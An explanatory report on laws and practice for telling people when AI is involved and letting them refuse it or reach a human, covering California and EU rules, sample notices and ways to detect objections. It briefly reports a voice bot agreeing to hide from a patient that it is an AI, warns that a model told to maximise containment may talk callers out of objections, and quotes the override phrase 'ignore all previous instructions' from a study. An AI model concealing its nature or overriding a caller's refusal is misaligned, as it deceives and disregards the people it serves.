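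Business groups objected. Writing for a coalition on 9 April, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, called the five- and ten-minute limits "nonstarters". Five days later Zbur amended the bill to allow 15 minutes to reach a human, 15 minutes for any one hold and an hour for all holds together, and to require only a good-faith effort. GovTech reports that lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour to make the first connection. Zbur refused to go beyond 15 minutes because he wanted people to be able to finish a call during their lunch break.

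The coalition gained more time through appointments. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the June version, gives the appointment limit as one hour in its summary but one business day in its detailed account of the bill. The enacted text confirms one business day. A business can therefore meet the deadline by giving a worker who calls during her lunch hour an appointment for the next morning, which is not what Zbur described.

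Many people say they would not hold for even 15 minutes. The Judiciary Committee cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a human than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more. People calling about a wrong bill may be more patient than their survey answers suggest, but some will probably give up if a deployer uses the full 15 minutes.

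### Arguments over the time limits

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents customer service staff, sponsored the bill. It argued that AI tools trap people in loops of scripted answers, leave their problems unsolved and threaten workers' jobs. A wider coalition of unions gave the example of a customer whose health could suffer because they cannot reach a pharmacist.

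The argument about unsolved problems has good support, since live agents resolved about twice as large a share of requests as chatbots did in the survey by Kagan and colleagues. AB 1609 is less certain to protect jobs. It counts contractors as customer service agents and does not require them to be in California, so a company could comply by sending calls to a contractor abroad. The unions have an obvious interest in rules that require human staff, though this does not make their account of chatbots wrong.

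Businesses argued that deadlines would make service worse because agents would hurry. CalChamber's April letter describes a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to move a pension. The company has to confirm the death, the caller's identity and the caller's legal authority, and a rushed agent might let a fraudster through. Such a call should take a long time, but AB 1609 limits only how long the customer waits or sits on hold, not how long the agent can talk to them. The objection is stronger against the March version, under which ten minutes spent checking documents could have used up all the time allowed.

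In a second letter on 15 June, CalChamber (2026) argued that companies need to deal with urgent calls first. For an energy supplier, a caller who smells gas should come before one who disputes a bill. The 15-minute limit could pull staff away from the gas call, but the supplier can avoid this by scheduling a call about the bill. At that point the bill before the legislature gave businesses an hour to make a scheduled call, or until an hour into the next business day if the request came late, unless the customer preferred another day. CalChamber asked for 48 hours and warned that companies might otherwise have to staff for peak demand at all times. The 25 June version extended the limit for scheduled calls to one business day. Neither letter gives a figure for the extra staff any version would need, so the added cost is uncertain.

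In the same letter, businesses asked for a more important change, under which the duty would start only if the chatbot was "unable to address the customer's concerns". A customer who said "I want a person" as soon as the voice agent answered would have had to let it try first, so the right would have protected only people whom the AI had failed to help. Legislators did not adopt the change.

The Reason Foundation preferred to drop response times and judge companies by whether they resolve customers' problems. It argued that this standard would stay relevant as AI improves, whether a human or an AI resolves the problem. For a caller who only wants the right balance on her bill, this is arguably a better rule than a deadline, because a human who answers in four minutes may not help. But someone has to define resolution, and a company that used its containment rate, the share of calls that never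 reach a human, would count callers who gave up as resolved. Refusing AI also carries no weight under this standard, since the AI could meet it by solving the problem of someone who had asked it to stop.

### Narrower rights in California and Europe

California already had the kind of rule the business coalition wanted. AB 578, in force since January 2026, requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human when the automated system cannot deal with their concern. It also requires refunds when an order is wrong or never arrives. Customers have to try the automated system first, and the law sets no deadline for connecting them to a human. That may be reasonable for a missing dinner, because most people only want a prompt automatic refund.

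European Union law gives consumers a right to human intervention when they buy financial services at a distance, such as loans or insurance online. Directive 2023/2673 created this right by adding Article 16d to the Consumer Rights Directive, and member states have had to apply it since 19 June 2026. If a company uses online tools such as a chatbot or automated advice, the consumer can ask for a human before signing the contract, even if the tool has not failed. The human must use the same language as the company's pre-contract information.

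After the contract begins, the right applies only "in justified cases", which the article does not list. It is therefore harder for a borrower who has fallen behind on payments to insist on a human than for someone still choosing a loan, though the borrower may need one more. The article sets no time limit, and the penalties depend on national law.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions, not conversations. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a bank that lets software reject a loan application with no human involved. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent,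 the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves Article 22 with little effect in health care. An ambient scribe makes no decisions, so the article does not cover it. A diagnostic tool may greatly influence a decision, but Article 22 does not apply if a doctor really considers the tool's output and makes the diagnosis. A patient who says he does not want AI in his care therefore cannot use Article 22 to have the tool switched off.

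European data protection law could help a patient if the doctor merely approved whatever the software recommended. European regulators' guidance requires human involvement to be meaningful, so the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A hospital's urgency score might also qualify if staff always followed it, but that would extend a ruling about lending.

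When a medical decision does fall under Article 22, stricter rules apply because it involves health data. The hospital needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the hospital relies on consent, the patient can withhold it.

Proposed laws may add further rights to human contact. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, together with a directive to simplify consumer law. Neither has legal force until the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt it. New York City's customer service rules are also still a proposal, so callers cannot yet rely on them.

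### Who has no right to a human

A Californian whose energy supplier earns $400 million a year has no claim under AB 1609, even if the supplier uses the same voice agent as a larger company and it makes the same mistakes. Users of free services have no claim in California either. They are better off in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools.

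AB 1609 does not bind public bodies, so it does not give people a right to reach a human at a benefits office. Most Americans in the Johns Hopkins survey wanted that right to cover public bodies too. Any right the fifteen-year-old has to refuse her AI tutor would have to come from education rules.

The largest gap is in what people can refuse. AB 1609 and AB 578 help people who object to talking to an AI, but neither lets anyone refuse to have an AI record a conversation or analyse a case. A caller in California can reach a human within 15 minutes, but that human may be reading answers suggested by an AI. None of the laws below gives patients the right to a diagnosis by physicians alone, which Ploug and Holm propose.

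| Law | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Time limit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609, from 1 January 2027 | Californian customers of private businesses with over $500 million in revenue, with exemptions including free services and hospitals' health care communications | The customer asks for a human | A good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Civil penalties of up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per violation; only public prosecutors can sue |
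| California AB 578 | Customers of food delivery platforms | The automated system cannot deal with the concern | None fixed | Refund for a wrong or undelivered order |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Consumers buying financial services at a distance from companies that use online tools | The consumer asks, before the contract or in justified cases after it | None fixed | Depends on national law |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People in the EU subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects | The decision itself; the person can then ask for human intervention | One month to respond to a request, which the company can extend by two | Complaint to a data protection authority, court action and compensation |
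| EU Digital Services Act | Users of online platforms and similar services | The user contacts the provider | None fixed | Complaint to a national regulator, and compensation for loss |

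## Telling people that AI is involved

A patient who doesn't know that an ambient scribe is running can't ask the doctor to switch it off, even if the clinic's policy allows it. Even people who know that AI is used in their care often understand little about it. In a Pew Research Center survey, 16% of US adults said a provider had used AI in their care, but only 22% of them, or less than 4% of all adults, felt they understood very or extremely well how it was used.

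### Four things to disclose

A deployer may have four different things to tell the person served:

- that the speaker, or the writer of a message, is an AI
- that AI is working in the background, for instance drafting a note or ranking a queue
- what happens to the person's data, including who receives it and how long they keep it
- how to decline, and what will happen then

A caller who learns that she is talking to an AI still doesn't know whether the supplier will later use software to analyse her behaviour from the recording. The man with the long-standing illness heard about the scribe from his doctor, but he may not realise that a company receives the recording. Most disclosure laws only require telling people that they are talking to an AI, and don't require explaining how to decline.

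### Intent to deceive and the reasonable person

The State of California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), or SB 1001, makes it unlawful to use an online bot with intent to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity. The law applies only if the deployer also meant to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A deployer that clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

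SB 1001 doesn't protect the woman with the wrong energy bill, because it covers websites and apps, not phone lines, and nobody is trying to sell her anything. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes a mock call for a dermatology office, using a voice bot from Bland AI. The bot was instructed to disclose that it was an AI, but it readily agreed to hide this from the patient: "Jessica won't even know she's talking to an AI agent." SB 1001 would probably not cover that call. AB 410 would have required every bot to identify itself before an interaction and to answer truthfully when asked, but a committee held the bill in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

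Newer laws use a "reasonable person" test, which depends on how the conversation would appear to an ordinary user. Maine's law, in force since September 2025, requires notice when a reasonable consumer could not tell the chatbot from a human, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that plaintiffs do not have to prove that the bot misled or injured anyone. California applies a similar test to companion chatbots, but not to bots that only provide customer service. For those, AB 1609 has a separate disclosure clause that covers large businesses.

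Suppose the energy supplier gives its voice agent breath sounds and small hesitations because callers disliked its earlier, flat voice. The supplier may not have intended to deceive anyone, so a law that depends on intent would be hard to enforce against it. Under the newer reasonable-person test, the supplier would have to disclose the AI if ordinary callers might take the voice for a human. It could find this out by playing the voice to some of them. This makes the test much more useful to callers, although a reasonable person may notice things that an 84-year-old with poor hearing does not.

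### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes more account of such callers. Its disclosure rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. An amending regulation published in July 2026 gave developers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but it did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

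Article 50(1) of the Act requires the developer, which it calls the "provider", to design the system so that people learn they are interacting with an AI by the time of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It does not apply when the system is open to the public and the AI would be less obvious to some users, such as elderly or disabled people. An energy supplier's billing line is open to everyone, so its voice agent has to identify itself as an AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

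The guidelines also describe what counts as a notice. A phone agent needs a spoken statement at the start, and a distinctive tone alone is not enough. The word "assistant" is too ambiguous, and a statement that a website's services use AI is too general. A notice for children has to be easy for them to understand. For health advice and complaints, the Commission expects that reminders will probably be necessary.

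Article 50(1) does not cover the case of the man whose doctor uses a scribe, because the Commission lists transcription tools among the systems outside the article's scope, along with software that helps a human agent reply to customers. Other EU rules partly fill this gap. Data protection law has its own requirements to inform people, and the AI Act separately requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 50(1) is meant to help people judge what an AI tells them and how far to trust it, and it does not require anyone to offer a way to decline.

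### California's rule for clinical messages

*California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) requires a clinical message from generative AI to include a notice that AI produced it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email and throughout a chat or video. On a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and at the end. By the end it is too late to refuse the call, but a patient who has just heard an AI explain her test results can still contact a nurse to check them. The Future of Privacy Forum, in its *Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities*, expects that being able to reach a human will help patients avoid automated "doom loops".

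Because the law exempts messages that a licensed professional has reviewed, a patient who has refused AI could receive a message that an AI drafted and his doctor approved, and never find out. The doctor's review may catch mistakes, but it doesn't address an objection to AI itself. A clinic that agrees to keep AI out of his messages needs to note this in his record, so that staff know to write to him themselves.

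| Law | What triggers the notice | When it must come | Must it explain how to reach a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | A deployer would otherwise be using an online bot to deceive someone over a sale or a vote | No fixed time | No |
| Maine's chatbot law | A reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human | No fixed time | No |
| Utah's AI law, as amended in 2025 | The consumer asks, or the interaction is "high-risk" | When the consumer asks, or during the high-risk interaction | No |
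| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | A person interacts directly with an AI, and this is not obvious | By the first interaction | No |
| California AB 3030 | Generative AI produces a clinical message that no licensed professional has reviewed | At the top of a letter, at the start and end of a call, throughout a chat or video | Yes |

### What disclosure does to people's choices

The best-known experiment on disclosure, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a human or a voice bot. When the bot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchase rates fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

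Voice agents and the public's experience of them have changed a great deal since 2019, and later studies found much smaller effects. Only 5% of applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment refused to continue with an agent that identified itself at the start, and the chatbot label reduced uptake by at most about 10 percentage points in the experiments by Kagan and colleagues. The settings also differ, because a job applicant has something to lose by hanging up, unlike someone who gets an unexpected sales call. The woman with the wrong bill is closer to the applicant, since she needs something from the call.

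The main evidence on ambient scribes is the New York survey by Lawrence and colleagues, in which consent fell from 82% with a brief description to 55% with a detailed one. The study was observational, and the researchers say they cannot identify causes. The detailed description also added several facts at once, so it is unclear which of them put patients off.

Of the 103 patients in the survey, 84 consented after the brief description, and 61 did not want the software's vendor to have their data. Those numbers add up to 145, so at least 42 patients agreed to the scribe but objected to something that scribes commonly involve. Some of them may have thought the scribe was worth it anyway, but others probably did not realise what they were agreeing to.

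Refusals can be much rarer in ordinary use. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused the scribe when clinics used standard notices such as signs or a spoken explanation. In New York, 18% refused even after the brief description. The two groups of patients may differ, but a clinic that only posts a sign also doesn't ask patients for an answer, and some patients may never have read it.

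### Why a deployer might say less

These results give a deployer a financial reason to disclose as little as the law allows. If the New York figures held for a clinic with 1,000 visits a month, the scribe could draft 816 notes with the brief description but only 553 with the detailed one, leaving doctors to write 263 more themselves. A company that sells by phone would lose a fifth of its sales if disclosure had even a quarter of the effect it had in 2019.

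Individual staff have similar reasons. One doctor in the New York study called a full consent conversation a waste of time when every second of a visit counts. Some doctors relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike the scribe. This may spare those patients an awkward question, but the clinic will then see few refusals and may conclude that hardly anyone objects.

A deployer should judge a notice by asking a sample of people afterwards what the AI does and how they could have refused it, because this teaches it more than counting how many agreed. Saying little about the AI is also risky, because people may find out later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that users often feel deceived when they discover that a bot took the place of a real person.

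### When to tell people

If a voice agent identifies itself as AI at the start, the caller can ask for a human before she has spent ten minutes explaining her bill. DLA Piper reports that New Jersey requires this of bots that sell or advertise merchandise or real estate. Maine does not specify when the notice must come, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. If the notice comes late, the caller has already had most of the conversation she might have refused. Sellers might still prefer to wait, since Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure hurt sales less.

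Utah's law originally required notice at the start. Since the 2025 amendment, Cooley explains, a chatbot has to identify itself only in "high-risk" interactions or when a consumer asks directly. Disclosing only when asked works badly with a convincing voice, because people who believe they are talking to a human have no reason to ask. An AI should give notice at the start and also answer truthfully when asked. The European Commission requires both, and wants the system to identify itself when the person seems confused about what they are talking to.

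Calls the AI makes are a special case because the person did not choose to have the conversation. US federal law generally forbids calls with an AI-generated voice to homes and mobile phones without prior consent. In California, before an automatic dialling device plays a recorded message, a live human voice must ask whether the person agrees to hear it and must say if the message uses an artificial voice.

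A patient needs to know about an ambient scribe before it starts recording. The New York doctors disagreed about who should ask. One preferred to ask just before pressing the record button, because otherwise "it feels sneaky somehow". Another wondered, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients before the visit, such as through the online portal or at the front desk, and confirming their choice in the room. A patient can then refuse without facing the doctor, and no one is recorded on the basis of a forgotten form. They also advise keeping this consent separate from the general form for treatment.

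A deployer needs to ask again when the AI takes on a new function. Suppose an update lets the clinic's scribe suggest diagnoses. Far fewer of the New York patients were comfortable with AI-supported diagnosis than with routine note-writing, so many who had accepted the scribe would probably object to the update. The clinic should keep the new function off for each patient until that patient agrees. For phone calls, the Commission recommends a reminder when the AI's role changes mid-call, such as when an agent that has been explaining a bill starts to negotiate a payment plan.

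### A layered notice for clinics

Patients want more detail than a doctor has time to give. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes dividing the information into layers, which would take about 60 to 90 seconds:

1. One sentence tells the patient that an AI will assist the clinician and that a human remains responsible.
2. A 30-second "AI Fact Label" explains in plain language what the AI is for, its main limits, and any groups of patients for whom it may work less well.
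3. A QR code or a link in the patient's record leads to a longer explanation for anyone who wants it.

The clinician then asks the patient to explain in his own words what the AI adds and where it falls short, a check called *teach-back*. The clinician also offers a clear way to opt out. The patient's record stores his choice with the model's name and version, which would show whether he agreed before or after an update. But software can record consent that nobody gave, which would make the record useless.

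The proposal is untested. Giving the full notice to 20 patients a day would take a doctor 20 to 30 minutes, which could use up much of the time a scribe saves. Giving it only at the first use and after any change would be more practical.

A bigger problem is that the opening sentence mentions neither the patient's data nor the right to decline, and a busy clinic may tell patients nothing more. In the New York survey, 101 of 103 patients said that who had access to the recordings was important or very important to their decision. For a scribe, the first layer should therefore cover both data and the right to decline, and the name of the model can be left to the third.

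### A sample opening for a phone agent

The energy supplier's voice agent could open like this:

> "You're through to the billing line. I'm an AI system, not a person. If you go on, we'll record this call and keep the recording for 90 days. You can say 'don't record' if you'd rather we didn't. To speak to a person, you can say 'person' at any time. The wait is about eight minutes. Otherwise, what are you calling about?"

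| Words | What they do |
|---|---|
| "I'm an AI system, not a person." | Identify the speaker more clearly than "assistant", which could be a human's job title |
| "If you go on, we'll record this call and keep it for 90 days." | Tell the caller about her data before she has said anything private |
| "Say 'don't record' if you'd rather we didn't." | Let her refuse the recording and still use the AI |
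| "To speak to a person, say 'person' at any time." | Tell her how to refuse the AI, now or later in the call |
| "The wait is about eight minutes." | Let her weigh the human route against the AI |
| "Or tell me why you're calling." | Let a willing caller carry on without another question |

The opening takes a little over 20 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, which some callers will find long. The supplier could shorten it by not recording calls, but it should keep the way to reach a person. If it also uses software to analyse the recordings, it needs to add a few words about that.

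### A sample opening for a clinic

KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* gives an example of what a doctor might ask, which is whether the patient is OK with an AI scribe helping to take notes. This discloses the AI and its task. But the patient may not realise that the scribe records him or that another company is involved, and he doesn't know what will happen if he says no. A fuller version would take the doctor less than half a minute:

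> "I'd like to use AI software that records our conversation and drafts my notes. I check every draft. The recording goes to the company that makes the software, which deletes it after 30 days. If you'd rather not, I'll type the notes myself, and your care will be the same. You can also ask me to pause the recording. Shall I turn it on or leave it off?"

The doctor says "records" because a patient might think a scribe only takes notes. "I check every draft" shows who is responsible for the note. The sentence about the company addresses the objection that most of the New York patients had. By promising to type the notes, the doctor lets the patient know that a non-AI route exists and that he won't be punished for choosing it. Pausing is useful for sensitive subjects, since 35% of the New York patients said they would be likely to censor themselves about mental health and 41% about sexual health.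 The last question presents "on" and "off" as equal options, so he can refuse without contradicting his doctor.

Each of these statements has to be true of the clinic that uses it, and the doctor may not know whether it is. Many of the doctors in New York were unsure how the vendor stored or secured the data. KFF Health News reports that companies may use patients' data to improve their software without telling the patients, and that they have much more freedom to use it once they have removed identifying details. If the vendor deletes the recording after 30 days but keeps an anonymised transcript, the sample wording would be misleading. The clinic has to get these facts from the vendor before it writes the notice.

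### Notices that fail

A deployer can include every necessary fact in a notice and still leave people uninformed. The European Commission does not accept a notice that people can easily miss, such as one that appears only in the terms of use or under several layers of menus. A patient who signs a registration form that mentions the clinic's AI scribe on page nine may well be surprised to see the microphone.

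A spoken notice can also be too fast. If the supplier sped up the sample opening to fit into eight seconds, the agent would be speaking at more than 400 words a minute, over twice the pace of normal conversation. An inspector couldn't tell this from the transcript, so somebody has to phone the line and listen, preferably someone who hasn't read the script.

Other notices are clear but offer no alternative to AI. A caller who hears "This call uses AI and may be recorded" knows what is happening but can refuse only by hanging up. Such a notice might well satisfy Article 50(1) or Maine's law. If the supplier has no staff to take her call, better wording would not help, because the supplier could not truthfully offer her a person.

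## Recognising an objection

The sample opening for the energy supplier's billing line invites callers to say "person" if they want one. Some will, but others will say "oh no, not one of these", ask whether they are talking to a robot, or say nothing. The supplier has to decide in advance what its voice agent will do in each case.

### Levels of clarity

The table runs roughly from the clearest signs to the least clear.

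| Sign | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I don't want AI in my care" | Stop every AI function that can safely stop at once, then ask about the scope if several are in use |
| Request for a human | "I want a person" | Begin the handoff without asking why |
| Question that may hide an objection | "Are you a robot?" | Answer truthfully and mention the human route |
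| Repeated short answers | "Bill." "No." "The bill." | Ask once whether the caller would prefer a person |
| Silence | No reply for ten seconds | Ask once whether the caller is still there, and offer a person |
| Hanging up | The line goes dead after "I'm an AI system" | Log a possible objection, and offer a person early if she calls back |
| Physical signs in a room | A patient covers the microphone | Staff pause the recording and ask |

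Someone who asks "Are you a robot?" may be curious, may want to know before reading out a card number, or may be about to refuse. The system doesn't have to work out which, because a truthful answer that mentions the option of speaking to a person is useful in all three cases.

Short answers are weak evidence of an objection to AI. Many callers learned to speak in single words from older phone menus that recognised nothing else, and people with limited English may do the same. Repetition is stronger evidence. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) includes a test in which a support agent should escalate once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, even in different words. A message that adds new information doesn't count. The rule is meant to detect failing service, but a caller who has asked the same thing three times would probably accept a human if the agent offered one.

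A silent caller may be looking for her bill. A caller who hangs up may have got what she needed, although that is unlikely if she hangs up two seconds after hearing that she is talking to an AI.

An ambient scribe usually receives only sound, so the doctor has to notice if a patient keeps glancing at the microphone. Such signs matter more when a patient may be unable to refuse in words.

One clarifying question is appropriate when the answer would change what happens next. A caller who says "I want a person" doesn't need to be asked why, since she should get one whatever her reasons are. The patient who doesn't want AI in his care should be asked what he is refusing, because the scope of his refusal is unclear. The doctor should switch off the AI scribe before asking, so that it doesn't record his answer.

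### The US rule on automated calls

American law on automated calls already addresses how to recognise a refusal made in a person's own words. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a company generally needs a person's consent to call or text her with an autodialler or to call her with an artificial voice, and she can withdraw that consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Act. Some political callers want an exception. Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported on a request to loosen the rules, including for AI voices, and The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the request as pending in October.

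The Act's consent rule doesn't cover the woman who phones her supplier, because she makes the call, but it is still a good model for deciding what counts as a refusal. The FCC's *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls* (2024) names seven replies to a text message that always withdraw consent: "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" and "unsubscribe". Any other reply counts if "a reasonable person would understand those words" as a request to withdraw. The 2024 rule also barred companies from choosing one method of withdrawing consent and accepting no other.

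The FCC has since reversed that last part. From 25 November 2026, a company may name an exclusive method for opting out, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). The method can be an automated voice or keypad option, the seven standard replies, or a website or phone number. The company must state the method clearly in the call or text, and can then ignore requests made any other way. A company that names no method must still accept any reasonable wording.

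A September draft of the order, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), gives the reasons for the change. Banks said that recognising non-standard wording required costly systems, and other businesses said that staff had to process odd requests by hand, which caused delays. One trade group alleged that some people worded requests ambiguously so that they could sue when the company missed them. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents consumers' interests, also supported exclusive methods if they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed.

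These reasons are weaker for a voice agent. The supplier's software can already understand "you've charged me twice for March", so the supplier can hardly argue that "get this thing off my phone" is too difficult. Callers also hear the instructions only once, perhaps five minutes before they object, and can't reread them as they could in a text. The 2024 approach therefore suits conversations with AI better. It lists expressions that always count and also accepts any other wording that a reasonable person would understand.

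The list has to be different, because a caller who says "cancel" to an energy supplier probably wants to end her contract. "Speak to a person", "real human", "no AI" and "stop recording" would be better entries. A caller who says only "person" right after the agent offers that option has plainly chosen it.

The FCC's 2024 rule also shows how to limit a clarifying question. If someone had agreed to several kinds of message and then replied "stop", the company could send one text asking whether she meant all of them. The text couldn't advertise anything or try to change her mind. If she didn't answer, the company had to stop every kind of message that needed her consent, and if she replied "stop" again, it couldn't ask a second time.

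The November change lets companies read some refusals more narrowly. If a customer opts out of an informational message, such as a payment reminder, the company may stop only that category of message. The FCC argues in its draft that the customer may still want fraud alerts, and consumer groups agreed that the broader reading went too far. An opt-out from marketing still ends all marketing from that company.

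A clinic could use both approaches. If the man won't say which functions he objects to, the clinic can leave off the scribe and the diagnostic tool, which his doctor can work without. But if software also checks his prescriptions for dangerous combinations, the clinic should ask him about that check specifically before switching it off.

### Four ways to detect an objection

With a keyword list, the system acts whenever a caller uses one of a fixed set of words or phrases. This costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. But it misses objections that use other wording, and it ignores context, so "person" triggers it in "I'm the person who pays the bill", as does "agent" in "my letting agent".

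Matching messages against a list of words and phrases can wrongly flag many of them. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran a list designed to find hostility towards chatbots over about 1.5 million messages from 2023, then had an AI judge check samples of the flagged messages. It judged 82% of the sampled matches genuine for attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules, but only 30% for insults and 11.5% for profanity. People who try to get round a chatbot's rules often copy a formula such as "ignore all previous instructions", whereas people swear for many reasons. A deployer who uses a list to recognise objections should therefore include whole phrases and leave out swear words.

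The list also missed cases. The researchers checked 29 messages that neither the list nor a second detector had flagged, and found four that one of them should have caught. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and the messages came from people testing chatbots in 2023, who may not talk like customers disputing an incorrect bill.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell objections from other speech, so it can catch "get this thing off my phone" even if nobody thought to list the phrase. Mazza and Levi describe small classifiers as fast and cheap, and as accurate as much larger models on a single narrow rule, but less accurate when a rule combines several conditions. Whether a caller wants a human is a narrow enough question, but which of four AI functions a patient has refused, and whether he has since changed his mind about any of them,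 probably isn't. A classifier trained only on calls from one region may also miss how people object elsewhere.

The deployer can also leave the decision to the LLM that is already talking to the caller. This model has the whole conversation as context, so it can distinguish a letting agent from a human agent and handle a refusal that covers only some functions. But its judgement is less consistent. On one of Mazza and Levi's tasks, matching a user's message to items on a screen, two strong reasoning models changed their answer at least once in five runs on 37% and 26% of the samples. Mazza and Levi chose that task because it makes stability difficult, so answers to a simple "I want a person" should vary much less.

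Their escalation test is closer to a customer service call. The models had to judge whether a support agent had escalated exactly when the three-repetition rule required it. A small model given the rule in a plain prompt was right 56% of the time. GPT-5.5, a strong reasoning model, reached 89%. The small model reached 82% when the researchers broke the rule into narrow questions and let ordinary code combine its answers. A supplier that wants to act on repeated requests should probably do the same and have code count the repetitions. This also makes it easier to see why a call went to a human.

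Another reason not to rely on the conversational model alone is that the supplier may have told it to resolve as many calls as possible without staff. A model with that instruction may try to talk the caller out of an objection. It may also do worse when people are upset. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations about moral and emotional problems and found that chatbots' failures became more likely as the user's emotions escalated. They did not study objections to AI, so this is only a reason for caution.

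A button or key needs no interpretation. If pressing zero always connects the caller to a person, the supplier doesn't need to recognise any speech, and the caller doesn't need to find the right words. A chat window can have a permanent "talk to a person" button, and a consulting room can have a switch on the microphone. But people have to know that the control exists. Pressing a key is awkward while driving, and some people can't easily use a keypad. A patient also can't use a single button to accept the typed note but refuse the recording.

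The four methods work best together, provided that the less certain ones cannot overrule the others. If the caller presses zero or uses a listed phrase, the handoff should begin regardless of the output of the classifier or the conversational model. The classifier can then look for objections in other wording, and the conversational model can ask about their scope. A caller who neither presses zero nor uses a listed phrase may still object, so the system has to keep checking for objections.

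### Accents, sarcasm and transcription errors

Many voice agents turn the caller's speech into text before an LLM or classifier processes it. A transcription mistake can reverse a refusal. If the software drops "don't" from "I don't want AI", the rest of the system receives "I want AI". This barely changes *word error rate*, the usual measure of transcription quality. One wrong word in a 200-word call is an error rate of 0.5%, which looks excellent. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about confirmation codes, which are useless if one character is wrong, and recommends checking the important items separately. For objections, testers can play recordings of the listed phrases to the system and count how many it acts on.

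EVA-Bench tested 12 voice-agent systems on 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight, with software playing the caller. Accents and background noise lowered some average scores by as much as 0.314 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effects differed greatly between systems. The scores cover whole tasks, so they don't measure how many objections a system would miss. But a supplier can't assume that an agent that works in a quiet office will also work for callers with accents or background noise. Results also varied when the researchers repeated the same scenario, so one successful test of "I want a person" is weak evidence that a system will recognise the request reliably.

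People speaking a second language may use wording that a native speaker wouldn't think of, such as "please, a human being", or switch languages when frustrated. The list of phrases should therefore include common requests in every language that many of the supplier's customers speak, even on an English-language line.

Comparable measurements for speech impairments and sarcasm are hard to find. Someone who stammers may pause long enough for the agent to interrupt or to treat the call as silent. A longer waiting time would help, and letting the caller press a key instead would help more. Sarcasm is hard to detect once software has turned speech into text, because "Oh, wonderful, a robot" then reads as a compliment. Some newer agents process the audio directly and might pick up the tone. For the others, the safest course is to treat any remark about the agent being a machine like the question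 "Are you a robot?" and mention how to reach a person. This wastes a few seconds if the caller really was pleased.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the supplier handles 10,000 conversations, of which 600 contain an objection. Its classifier finds 90% of the objections and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations. It therefore catches 540 objections, misses 60, and wrongly flags 470 of the other 9,400 conversations. About 53% of the 1,010 conversations it flags contain an objection.

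Nearly half the flags are wrong mainly because objections are uncommon. Even a small error rate among the other 9,400 conversations produces many false alarms. If only 100 conversations contained an objection, the same classifier would catch 90 and raise 495 false alarms, so only 15% of its flags would be right. A manager who looks only at the share of wrong flags may therefore underrate the classifier.

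The supplier can change these numbers without changing the classifier. Classifiers usually give each conversation a score, which ideally equals the probability that it contains an objection, and the supplier chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Call that probability *p*, the cost of a missed objection *M* and the cost of a false alarm *F*. Ignoring the conversation has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting is therefore cheaper whenever

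*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

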